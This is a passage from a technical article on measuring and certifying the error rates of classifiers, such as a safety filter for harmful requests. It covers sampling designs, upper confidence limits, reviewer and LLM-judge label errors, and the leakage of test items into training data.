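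In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) compared 13 sampling designs on 17 models that classify computer code, using 200 labels per test. Across three tasks, estimates from Neyman allocation over strata based on confidence were off from the true accuracy by 4.1 to 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.5 to 3.4 for plain random sampling. The two best designs spread their strata across the whole range of a risk score. One of them, which used confidence as the score, was off by 1.9 to 3.1 points.

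Their results also show that a design that finds many errors can still measure their frequency badly. On the task of recognising duplicated code, one design that favoured uncertain items found 83 errors in 200 labels, twice as many as random sampling found, but its accuracy estimates were off by 9.1 points.

### When the stratified test finds no errors

Suppose the developers improve the filter, repeat the test of 100,000 passed requests and find no misses. The weighted estimate and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the developers need an upper limit.

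If the true error rates are p_h, the probability of finding no errors is the product of (1 − p_h)^(n_h) over all strata, which is at most e^(−Σ n_h p_h). Let R be the largest W_h / n_h in any stratum. Then W_h is at most R × n_h in every stratum, so the overall error rate Σ W_h p_h is at most R × Σ n_h p_h. If the overall rate were above R × ln 20, Σ n_h p_h would be above ln 20, and the probability of finding no errors would be below 5%. If the test finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the overall error rate is therefore R × ln 20, or about 3R.

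This limit can hardly be improved without further assumptions, because all the errors might be in the stratum with the largest ratio of traffic to labels. If a stratum has 10% of the traffic and 1,000 labels, an error rate of 0.3% there would go undetected 5% of the time and would add 3 × 0.1 / 1,000, or 0.03%, to the overall rate.

The ratio W_h / n_h cannot be below 1/n in every stratum, because the W_h sum to 1 and the n_h sum to n. Proportional allocation makes the ratio 1/n in every stratum, which gives the lowest possible limit, 3/n, the same as a plain random sample. Any other allocation gives some stratum less than its share of labels and raises the limit.

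For the filter, Neyman allocation gives 83% of the labels to a stratum with 99% of the requests. The largest ratio is 0.99/(0.83n), or 1.19/n, so the limit is 19% higher than for a plain sample. If a test of 100,000 requests finds no misses, the limit on daily misses is 299 with plain sampling, 355 with Neyman allocation and 592 with equal allocation.

Stratifying can also raise the limit when the test finds errors. Suppose the original filter's test with Neyman allocation finds 13 misses in the top stratum and none in the rest. A simple overall limit, with at least 95% confidence, is the sum of the exact binomial limits for the two strata, each computed at 97.5% confidence. The top stratum contributes 133 daily misses and the rest 438, for a total of 570 after rounding. A plain random sample of the same size with one miss would give 473. The stratified estimate is much more precise, but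 its limit is higher because most of it comes from a stratum where the test found no misses.

Software engineers reached a similar conclusion about testing programs. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) compared random testing with dividing a program's inputs into groups and sampling each one. They found that dividing the inputs helped little unless the groups closely matched expected failures. *PSALM* (2025) cites formal proofs that sampling each group in proportion to its size is at least as likely as random sampling to reveal a fault, however the tester divides the inputs. This is not guaranteed for any other allocation, because all the faults may lie in a group that receives less than its proportional share of tests.

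Developers who know roughly where errors occur can use strata to measure them with far fewer labels. Errors may still occur elsewhere, and any limit the developers set on those errors still depends on how many examples they label there.

### Importance sampling

Developers can use importance sampling instead of forming strata. They draw each item x with a probability q(x) that they choose, rather than its natural probability p(x), and count each error found with weight p(x)/q(x). For example, an error on an item that is ten times as likely to be drawn as in a plain sample has a weight of 0.1. On average, the total weight of the errors divided by the number of draws equals the true error rate, because Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) over the items with errors equals Σ p(x) over the same items. This holds as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the classifier errs.

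The best sample would contain only items on which the classifier errs. The estimate would have no variance, but anyone who could draw such a sample would already know the error rate. In practice, developers use a proxy for error, such as the classifier's score or its uncertainty. If the proxy is good, the sample contains many errors with small weights.

Confident errors can ruin the estimate. Suppose the developers draw passed requests in proportion to the filter's score, and 5 of the 100 misses are so well disguised that they score only a hundredth of the average, which gives each a weight of 100. A test with 100,000 draws has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including any of them. If it includes one, that miss adds nearly 10,000 misses a day to the estimate. These five misses alone give the estimate a standard error of 223 misses a day, more than twice that of a plain random sample. The developers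 will almost certainly not notice, because they would usually estimate the variance from the errors in the sample, which almost never include these five.

A safeguard against large weights is to mix the chosen probabilities with the natural ones, which Marchant and Rubinstein suggest for samples that developers want to reuse for other measures. If a tenth of the draws come from a plain random sample, no weight can exceed 10. When the test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is the largest weight times 3/n, by the same argument as for strata. With an even mixture, no weight can exceed 2, so this limit is at most twice the limit for a plain sample.

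Marchant and Rubinstein go further and update the probabilities as labels arrive. They tested their method on seven datasets, and in the most unbalanced one, negatives outnumbered positives by 3,381 to 1. They estimated the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are right. With 2,000 labels, their method gave the most precise estimate, or tied for the most precise, on all but one dataset. On a task of matching records from two databases, plain sampling and proportional stratified sampling both had at least ten times the squared error of the methods that favoured informative items. When the classes were nearly balanced, plain sampling was competitive.

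Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined the two ideas at Amazon by dividing the items into strata, allocating labels proportionally and using importance sampling within each stratum. The strata are meant to protect the estimate from a bad proxy. They tried the method on six datasets with error rates from 0.44% to 18.9%. The table shows the squared error of plain random sampling divided by that of their method.

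| Dataset | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Amazon's own data | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Amazon's own data | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Digits (a smaller set) | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |

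The ninefold gain on MNIST comes almost entirely from importance sampling, since strata alone did not help. The breast cancer data are better evidence for combining the two. The proxy there was so poor that importance sampling alone did worse than plain sampling, but adding strata made it better than plain sampling.

The combined method did worse than plain importance sampling in the last three rows. Two of these differences are well within the simulation error, but the one on the small digits set is probably real. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove when such losses occur. Proportional allocation prevents importance sampling from moving labels between strata, and the resulting loss can exceed the gain from stratifying. Their theory also allows for losses when the proxy is very poor.

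These gains are in the precision of an estimate, not in an upper limit. The lowest error rate tested is also about 440 times the share of misses among the requests the filter passed. When errors are as rare as those misses, a few badly placed ones affect the result much more.

### Separate limits for each group

A classifier may work badly for one group even when the limit on its average error rate is low. The developers can compute the exact binomial limit for each group from that group's test items alone. To have 95% confidence in all the limits together, they can split the permitted 5% chance of a wrong limit equally among the groups, as in the earlier example of fifty certificates.

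This adjustment, called the Bonferroni correction, raises the limit for a group of n items without errors from 3.0/n to 6.9/n with 50 groups and to 9.9/n with 1,000. The test sample has to grow mainly because every group needs its own items. To certify a miss rate of at most 1% in each of 50 groups, the developers need 688 harmful requests per group with none missed, or 34,400 in total, compared with 299 for a single overall limit of 1%.

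Small groups limit how quickly the test sample can be collected. If a language accounts for 0.1% of the filter's harmful requests, only one such request arrives per day, and collecting 688 takes almost two years even if the developers find every one. Importance sampling can reduce the labelling but cannot shorten the wait for these requests to arrive.

Limits for broad groups do not carry over to narrower ones. *CIFA* (2026) calls this problem "fairness gerrymandering". Suppose harmful requests are divided equally among short English, long English, short non-English and long non-English requests. The filter could miss 20% of the long English requests and 20% of the short non-English ones, but none of the rest. Its miss rate would then be 10% for English, for other languages, for short requests and for long ones, so testing those four broad groups would reveal no difference. Testing every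 combination quickly becomes impossible, since ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% for all of them would take about a million harmful requests.

### Groups nobody thought to define

Sometimes a classifier fails on a group that the test data do not identify, a problem researchers call hidden stratification. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups that do not always match the available records. For example, a classifier may rely on a mark that one hospital's equipment leaves on its images.

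Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, looked for such groups in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, and it caught 47% of the cases in the test set. Across groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, age, race and the direction of the X-ray, it caught between 39% and 60%. They then used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 groups by visual similarity and the classifier's predictions. Across these groups, it caught between 10% and 98% of cases.

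They found the groups on validation data and measured the error rates on separate test images, with a correction for the number of comparisons. Using separate images matters because an algorithm that searches the test errors for bad groups will always find some, even if the errors are scattered at random.

However, part of the range follows from the method. The algorithm used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, so it tended to put images with high scores together. A classifier catches most cases in such a group but also raises many false alarms. In the group where it caught 98% of cases, it correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy patients. Only this group differed significantly from the rest in how well the classifier ranked sick patients above healthy ones, a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

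Other groups still look like real blind spots. The classifier caught about 10% of cases, plus or minus 10 percentage points, in a group made up largely of heavy men. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in another group with low accuracy. When they retrained the classifier to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They could not explain some groups. Two had similar descriptions, both mentioning visible medical devices, but the classifier caught 39% of cases in one and 15% in the other.

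An algorithm of this kind can suggest groups to test but cannot show that it has found them all. An overall limit also covers hidden groups, though only weakly. If the filter's overall miss rate is at most 1%, its miss rate in any group with a tenth of the harmful requests is at most 10%, because at worst all the misses fall in that group. This holds for every such group at once, with no correction for their number. For a group with 1% of the harmful requests, the same argument gives a limit of 100%. Lowering that limit to 10% requires an overall limit of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 harmful test requests without a miss. If the developers knew which group to test, 29 harmful requests from that group without a miss would be enough.

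## Wrong labels and errors nobody checks for

In the stratified test of the filter, if a reviewer mislabeled a single harmless request as harmful, the estimate of daily misses could more than double. Any reviewer who labels 100,000 requests will make mistakes, and when real misses are rare, false misses caused by labeling errors easily outnumber them.

### How reviewers' mistakes change the observed rate

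Two numbers describe how well a reviewer labels requests. Sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer calls harmful. Specificity, c, is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer calls harmless, so 1 − c is the reviewer's false alarm rate. If a share θ of the passed requests is truly harmful, the share that the reviewer reports as harmful is

p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

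The first term covers the real misses that the reviewer recognises, and the second covers harmless requests reported by mistake. For a filter that misses nothing, θ is zero and p is 1 − c, the reviewer's false alarm rate. That rate is a floor on p, so a raw count of reported misses cannot show that the true miss rate is lower.

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% who checked all 9,980,000 requests that the filter passes each day would recognise 90 of the 100 misses but also report 9,980 harmless requests as misses, or about 100 false misses for each real one. In a random sample of 100,000 passed requests, the reviewer would report about 101 misses, and the exact binomial limit would be about 0.12%, or nearly 12,000 misses a day. This limit is valid, because false alarms raise it far more than overlooked misses lower it, but it is useless because the filter receives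 only 1,000 harmful requests a day.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developers know s and c, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. For the filter, p is about 0.1009%, and the formula correctly gives 100 misses a day. But it subtracts a false alarm rate of 0.1% from an observed rate that is barely higher. If the developers assume a specificity of 99.90%, the formula gives about 1,200 misses a day when the true specificity is 99.89%, and about −1,000 when it is 99.91%.

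Even when the developers know both rates exactly, the corrected estimate from 100,000 labels has a standard error of about 1,100 misses a day, compared with 100 for perfect labels. Matching the precision of 100,000 perfect labels would take about 125 times as many imperfect ones. In practice the developers also have to estimate the specificity. Even if they checked the reviewer on 10 million requests known to be harmless, the uncertainty in the specificity alone would give the corrected estimate a standard error of about 110 misses a day.

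*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example with a much higher rate. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A validation study had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. Correcting for these gave an estimated prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If none had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been −1.0%.

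### Reviewing the suspected misses again

A remedy that takes less work is to have a more careful reviewer recheck every suspected miss. The sample of 100,000 requests contains only about 101 of them. A second reviewer who makes no mistakes will remove all the false ones, which eliminates the floor.

This works less well if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), a study of image labels, points out that majority votes reduce random errors but do not fix systematic bias among the labellers.

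Even a perfect second reviewer never sees the real misses that the first reviewer called harmless. If the first reviewer recognises 90% of the misses, 10 of the 100 daily misses stay hidden, and the filter's miss rate appears to be 9.1% instead of 10%. The first reviewer may overlook many more, because a disguise that gets a request past the filter may also deceive a person. If the reviewer recognises only half, the miss rate appears to be 5.3%.

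The upper limit has to allow for this. The probability that a sampled request is a miss that the first reviewer reports and the second confirms is sθ. If the second review confirms none among n requests, the 95% limit on θ is 3/(sn) instead of 3/n, so a sensitivity of 50% doubles the limit.

The developers can estimate s by secretly adding known harmful requests to the first reviewer's queue. If the reviewer catches all of 30 such requests, the sensitivity on requests like these is at least 90% at 95% confidence. However, someone has already recognised the planted requests as harmful, so they may be easier to catch than those that nobody has recognised.

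### When reviewers see only flagged items

Some operators may review only the requests that the filter flags, since harmful ones are much more common there. The reviewers would correctly find that 4.5% of flags are right. But they would see only the harmful requests that the filter caught, so they would measure a miss rate of zero even if the filter missed 99% of harmful requests.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates a milder form with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

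The standard correction scales each group up to its full size. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal ones, so the scan's sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%. This assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were no more likely to have cancer than the others. Reviewing the passed requests that users complain about would violate the same assumption, because users are more likely to complain about harmful ones.

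When reviewers find few misses, one more or one fewer can also change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One false negative would have lowered it to 70%.

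The filter's developers would have the same difficulty if they reviewed all flagged requests and a random 100,000 of the passed ones, even with perfect labels. They would estimate a miss rate of 0% if they found no misses, 10% if they found one and 18% if they found two, and they would find none about 37% of the time. Sampling passed requests by score would make the estimate vary less.

A subtler bias arises when experts check the flagged requests and less skilled moderators check the passed ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. For the filter, any miss that the moderators overlook counts as a correct pass.

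### Label errors in standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong given a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged label, or each one in a random sample for the largest datasets. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with rates ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.1% for a collection of sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they found 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or 5.8%.

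These figures are minimums, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Volkov and colleagues later relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet images from scratch and found about 12% of the original labels wrong, twice the earlier figure. Some of the increase may come from their revised definitions of the categories.

As classifiers improve, label errors make up a growing share of their apparent mistakes. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers on the ImageNet images and found 1,892 images that every classifier got wrong. By the new labels, 61% of these were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object for which no classifier named a category present in the image.

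Language benchmarks have similar problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) rechecked 15 of them by inspecting every question that at least one leading model got wrong. For most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' failures came from errors in the answer key or badly written questions. The rest were real failures, some on very easy questions, and developers could easily have dismissed them as noise.

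Wrong labels can also hide errors. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) tested 16 AI agents that turn questions into database queries, before and after correcting part of a benchmark's answer key. On average, the corrections changed the grade on 16.4 of an agent's answers from wrong to right and on 8.0 from right to wrong.

### Language models as judges

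Testers increasingly use a language model, known as a judge, to label items that would be too expensive for people to label. Like any other reviewer, a judge has a sensitivity and a specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both rates from a smaller sample that people have also labelled, then using them in the Rogan-Gladen correction.

The judge's rates may differ between groups of items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, with GPT-5.4 judging whether the two items in each pair were similar. The estimated false alarm rate of 3.2% came from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. The correction also assumes that the rate is the same for all pairs.

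A judge's error rates measured on one model's answers may not hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that on biology questions, the same judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Fiedler also shows that using one set of rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. Developers who retrain a filter should likewise measure the judge again, because the new filter may miss different requests.

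Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) estimates the failure rate without requiring the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Testers calculate the share of a large sample that the judge marks as failures, then subtract the judge's average error on a small sample with human labels. Suppose the judge marks 6% of 100,000 chatbot answers as failures. On another 1,000 answers, the judge marks 60 and people mark 50, so the judge's rate is one percentage point too high and the estimate is 5%. If the judge and the people disagree on 20 of the 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.45 points, compared with 0.69 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, the same precision would take about 2,300 human labels.

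The method works with a judge of any quality, but it requires correct human labels, two random samples from the same population and a judge fixed beforehand. The usual interval also relies on a normal approximation, which fails when the human-labelled sample contains few or no failures. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that the method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples.

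It can still be less precise than human labels alone. If a judge labels passed requests with the same 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity as the reviewer above, its false alarms make the variance of the estimate about 100 times what it would be with the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge's labels less weight when they are uninformative. It can reduce the variance by at most a fraction equal to the squared correlation between human and judge labels. This fraction is about 0.66 for the chatbot answers but only 0.008 for the filter's misses, where the judge would therefore save less than 1% of the human labels.

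*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate together, by finding the values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. It restricts the judge's two rates to ranges calculated from the human-labelled sample, which reduces variance but can introduce bias.

On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other unstratified methods. A version that also divided the items by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. However, the simulations used failure rates between 40% and 60%.

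Their formulas also show why rare failures are harder to estimate. If the developers knew the judge's rates exactly, having it label 1,000 times as many requests as people did would reduce the variance of the estimated number of misses by the filter about ninefold. But an error of 0.001 percentage points in the judge's assumed false alarm rate would then shift the estimate by about 100 misses a day, which is about equal to the true number. A certificate cannot tolerate bias that might be acceptable in an estimate.

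*Noisy but Valid* (2026) studies how to test whether a failure rate is below a threshold while controlling the risk of a wrong approval. In its experiments, the judge-assisted test outperformed a test based on human labels alone in only some settings, typically when the judge had high sensitivity and a low false alarm rate.

For errors as rare as the filter's misses, a judge is more useful for choosing which requests people should label. The judge in the example would mark about 10,070 passed requests a day as harmful, including 90 of the 100 misses. If the developers put these requests in one stratum and the rest in another, Neyman allocation of correct human labels reduces the variance about eightfold compared with a plain random sample. The upper limit does not improve in the same way, just as it does not with strata based on the filter's score.

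### Cases on which experts disagree

The corrections above assume that each item has a true label. A reviewer who overlooks a threat in a long message has made a mistake and will probably admit it when shown the passage. But two experts may read the same message carefully and still disagree about whether it is a threat or a joke. More careful reviewing reduces oversights, but it may not settle disagreements like this.

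Northcutt and colleagues reported these cases separately. Most workers agreed on the correct label for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors. For another 597, most thought both the original and suggested labels applied, and for 598 there was no majority. Among 725 suspect labels on film reviews, 552 had no majority.

Sometimes the category is unclear. Volkov and colleagues had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and they revised their definitions repeatedly. They first asked people to label every visible object, but found that the labels then depended on how hard each person looked. Guo compared two human relabellings of ImageNet and found that they agreed on only 86% of the images about whether the original label was right.

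A filter's miss rate can depend heavily on how disputed cases are counted. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 clearly harmful requests a day, there are 2,600 that one expert in five would call harmful, and that the filter flags 600 of them. If a request counts as harmful only when most experts say it is, the filter misses 100 of 1,000, or 10%. If one expert in five is enough, it also misses 2,000 disputed requests, which makes 2,100 of 3,600, or 58%. Each figure is correct for its definition, so the developers have to choose a definition before the test and report it with the result.

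The choice also affects which judge testers select. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examined tasks in which several ratings of the same item can be correct. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for more than one correct rating.

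## Test items already seen by the model or its developers

A test with perfect labels can still mislead if the training data included the test items, or if the developers used them to choose the model or its threshold.

### What a leaked item is worth

Training data can contain exact duplicates of test items, or near copies that differ only in ways that do not matter, such as an image saved at another size. It can also contain paraphrases (semantic duplicates), which have the same content in different words. Training and test items can also share a source. Two scans of one patient are different images, but a model trained on one has already learned much that applies to the other. In the filter's case, a harmful request that circulates on public forums may reach the training data and the test set by different routes.

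Suppose the filter answers a share c of the n test items correctly from memory, and leaks are equally likely for easy and hard items. Only the other (1 − c)n items can reveal an error. If the true error rate is p, the probability of a perfect score is about (1 − p)^((1 − c)n), so the upper limit on p after a test with no errors is 3/((1 − c)n) instead of 3/n. If c is 28.8%, a figure from a real set of test images, the limit is about 4.2/n. A test of 299 harmful requests then provides as much evidence as 213 unseen ones, and its limit is 1.4% instead of 1%.

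Some overlap is harmless. If a spammer sends the same message every day, a filter that has memorized it will classify it correctly in use as well as in the test. A random sample of later traffic contains such repeats at the rate they occur in use, and overlap biases the test only when it exceeds that rate.

### Why models memorise exceptions

The formula is too optimistic if leaks are concentrated among the hard items, or if memorisation helps mainly on those items. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason to expect that memorisation helps mainly on hard items. It measures how far a model has memorised a training example's label by taking the probability that the model gets the label right after training on all the data, and subtracting the probability that it does so after training on everything except that example. The difference is close to 0 for a typical example,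 because the model can learn the same thing from similar examples, but it can be close to 1 for an unusual one.

Feldman's argument starts from data made up of many small groups, some so rare that the training set contains only one example from each. A learning algorithm cannot determine whether such an example comes from a group that will appear again or is an outlier that never will. Ignoring all these examples would cause errors on the groups that do reappear, so the most accurate strategy is to memorise them all. In one calculation, Feldman assumes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

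*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cites experiments on images and text that support the theory, but says it is unclear how well the theory's assumptions fit more typical datasets.

Having seen a test item in training matters most when the classifier would otherwise get it wrong. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 harmful test requests are ordinary and the filter catches them all, while the other 50 have one-off disguises that it misses unless it has seen them in training. If new disguises keep arriving at this rate, the true miss rate is 5%. But if exactly those 50 requests have leaked into the training data, the filter makes no errors on the test. With c set to 5%, the formula then gives an upper limit of about 0.3% on the miss rate, a sixteenth of the true rate. This is an extreme case, though people may well repost a clever disguise more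 often than a plain request.

### Leaks that do not raise the score

In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited three public collections of brain scans used in research on tumour recognition. In the most widely used one, 460 of 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near copy in the training set. The auditors could trace 201 test images to individual patients, and for 192 of these (95.5%) the training set contained another image of the same patient.

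They then trained nine kinds of network on the official training set and scored each with and without the 460 copied images. Removing the copies raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, by 0.9 percentage points on average. The weakest network gained 3.3 points and the best did not change. If the networks had answered from memory, their scores should have dropped. The numerator of 4.2 is therefore a worst case for this collection.

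Vangala and colleagues suggest that the networks trained too briefly to memorise individual images, or that the copied images were harder than the rest. They tested the second explanation with two models that had never trained on the collection. One did better on the copied images and the other did worse, so the test did not settle whether those images were harder.

The test is still unsound, even though removing the copies did not change the score, because other images of the same patients remained. The scans without tumours also came from a different source than most of the scans with tumours. A simple program that used only file properties, such as dimensions and file size, told the two groups apart with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%, compared with 98.9% for the best network. The networks receive only pixels, but differences between sources can affect those too. Nobody can tell from these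 scores how much a network has learned about tumours.

Copies of test items in the training data raise scores when the learning method can store individual examples. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran the same analyses with and without deliberate leaks on 2,047 tabular datasets and compared the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative. Copying a tenth of the evaluation rows into the training data raised the AUC for all six learning methods. The average increase was 0.37 times the standard deviation of the increase across datasets for naive Bayes, which keeps only summary statistics, and 1.11 times for decision trees, which can isolate single rows. The largest increases exceeded 0.07. Rescaling the data before splitting them, a mistake that textbooks stress, changed the AUC by at most 0.005.

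### Copies in the training data of language models

Many safety filters are language models with some additional training, so leaks of test items into the text used to train the underlying model matter too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted test questions into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly chose which questions to insert and how many copies of each to include (1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so differences in accuracy between the groups reflect the insertion and not the difficulty of the questions. In models trained on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. Accuracy on questions that were not inserted barely improved, and on one benchmark it got worse.

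*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) initially found large effects from contamination. A model with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of unseen questions, 65% of those inserted into its training data four times and 96% of those inserted 144 times. The model had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the amount recommended by research on the Chinchilla model. Developers now often use over ten times as many tokens per parameter.

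Bordt and colleagues trained a smaller model on data that included leaked test questions, then on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of fresh text. They could then no longer detect any advantage on the leaked questions, even those the model had seen 144 times. In a model with 7 billion parameters, four copies of each question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, and 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design and also found forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant after further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

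Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation was weaker in models trained on 500 billion tokens, and that a model given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training did not retain them. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes the conflicting results to differences in models' capacity to memorise and in how much memorising the test items would reduce training loss, which depends on the items' share of the training data.

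This forgetting is reassuring for benchmark averages, but less so for a certificate. It required new data, and part of the effect remained when Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens. Developers usually train a filter on its own labelled examples last, often going through them several times, so the effect of a test item among those examples has little chance to fade. Bordt and colleagues also left out single copies because these often changed accuracy by only one or two points, within their margin of error, but an effect of that size is too large to ignore when certifying a miss rate of 1%.

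### Paraphrases

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of a set of mathematics problems. At about 100 copies, accuracy jumped to nearly its maximum. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to the level of models that had never seen the problems, because the contaminated models had learned only the exact text.

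Larger models can benefit from paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, whose training data are public, and found that the data contained semantic duplicates of 76% of the problems in one programming benchmark and all of the problems in another. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version on worked solutions to paraphrased items from half of a benchmark of reasoning stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not seen, but it did not rise on a related benchmark. Training on texts that only resembled the items hardly helped. The gain from paraphrases varied, and was almost zero on a benchmark of logic puzzles.

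The gain on the unseen half means deleting the duplicated items may not repair a test. If a filter's developers write training requests in the style of the test set, the filter may do well even on test requests that have no duplicate, without doing any better on real traffic.

### Safety filters on newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared the accuracy of ten safety filters on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the filter with the best overall accuracy, scored 91.0% on the published prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts.

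Young suggests that published prompts may have leaked into the filters' training data. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate memorisation from difficulty. The new prompts were deliberately framed differently, so they may have been harder even for a filter that had memorised nothing. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, a smaller share than in the published set, and a permissive filter gets harmless prompts right simply by letting most prompts through. The variation between filters does not settle the cause, since they may differ in how well they handle unfamiliar framing. With 145 prompts the margin of error is about 8 points, so chance cannot explain the 57-point fall. Whatever the cause, the score on published prompts was a very poor guide to the score on new ones.

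A matched retest uses new items that are meant to be as hard as the old ones. For GSM1k, researchers wrote new school arithmetic problems to resemble those in the GSM8K benchmark and compared features of the two sets, such as the number of steps in a solution. If a model does much worse on the new problems, memorisation is a more likely explanation than difficulty. A matched retest of safety filters would need new prompts from the same kinds of source as the old ones, with the same proportion of harmful requests and evidence that the two sets are equally hard.

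### What searches for leaks miss

Developers commonly look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of words from the test items. This finds exact duplicates but misses most paraphrases. The Olmo team had cleaned their data with standard methods, yet Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact duplicates of 70% of the logic puzzles in one of the training sets, as well as many paraphrases.

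They searched by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They found duplicates of 28% of the problems in one programming benchmark when they checked only the closest match for each problem, and of 76% when they checked the closest 100. They had also screened only 1% of the data from the main stage of training. A search that finds no duplicates may therefore have been too small to find them.

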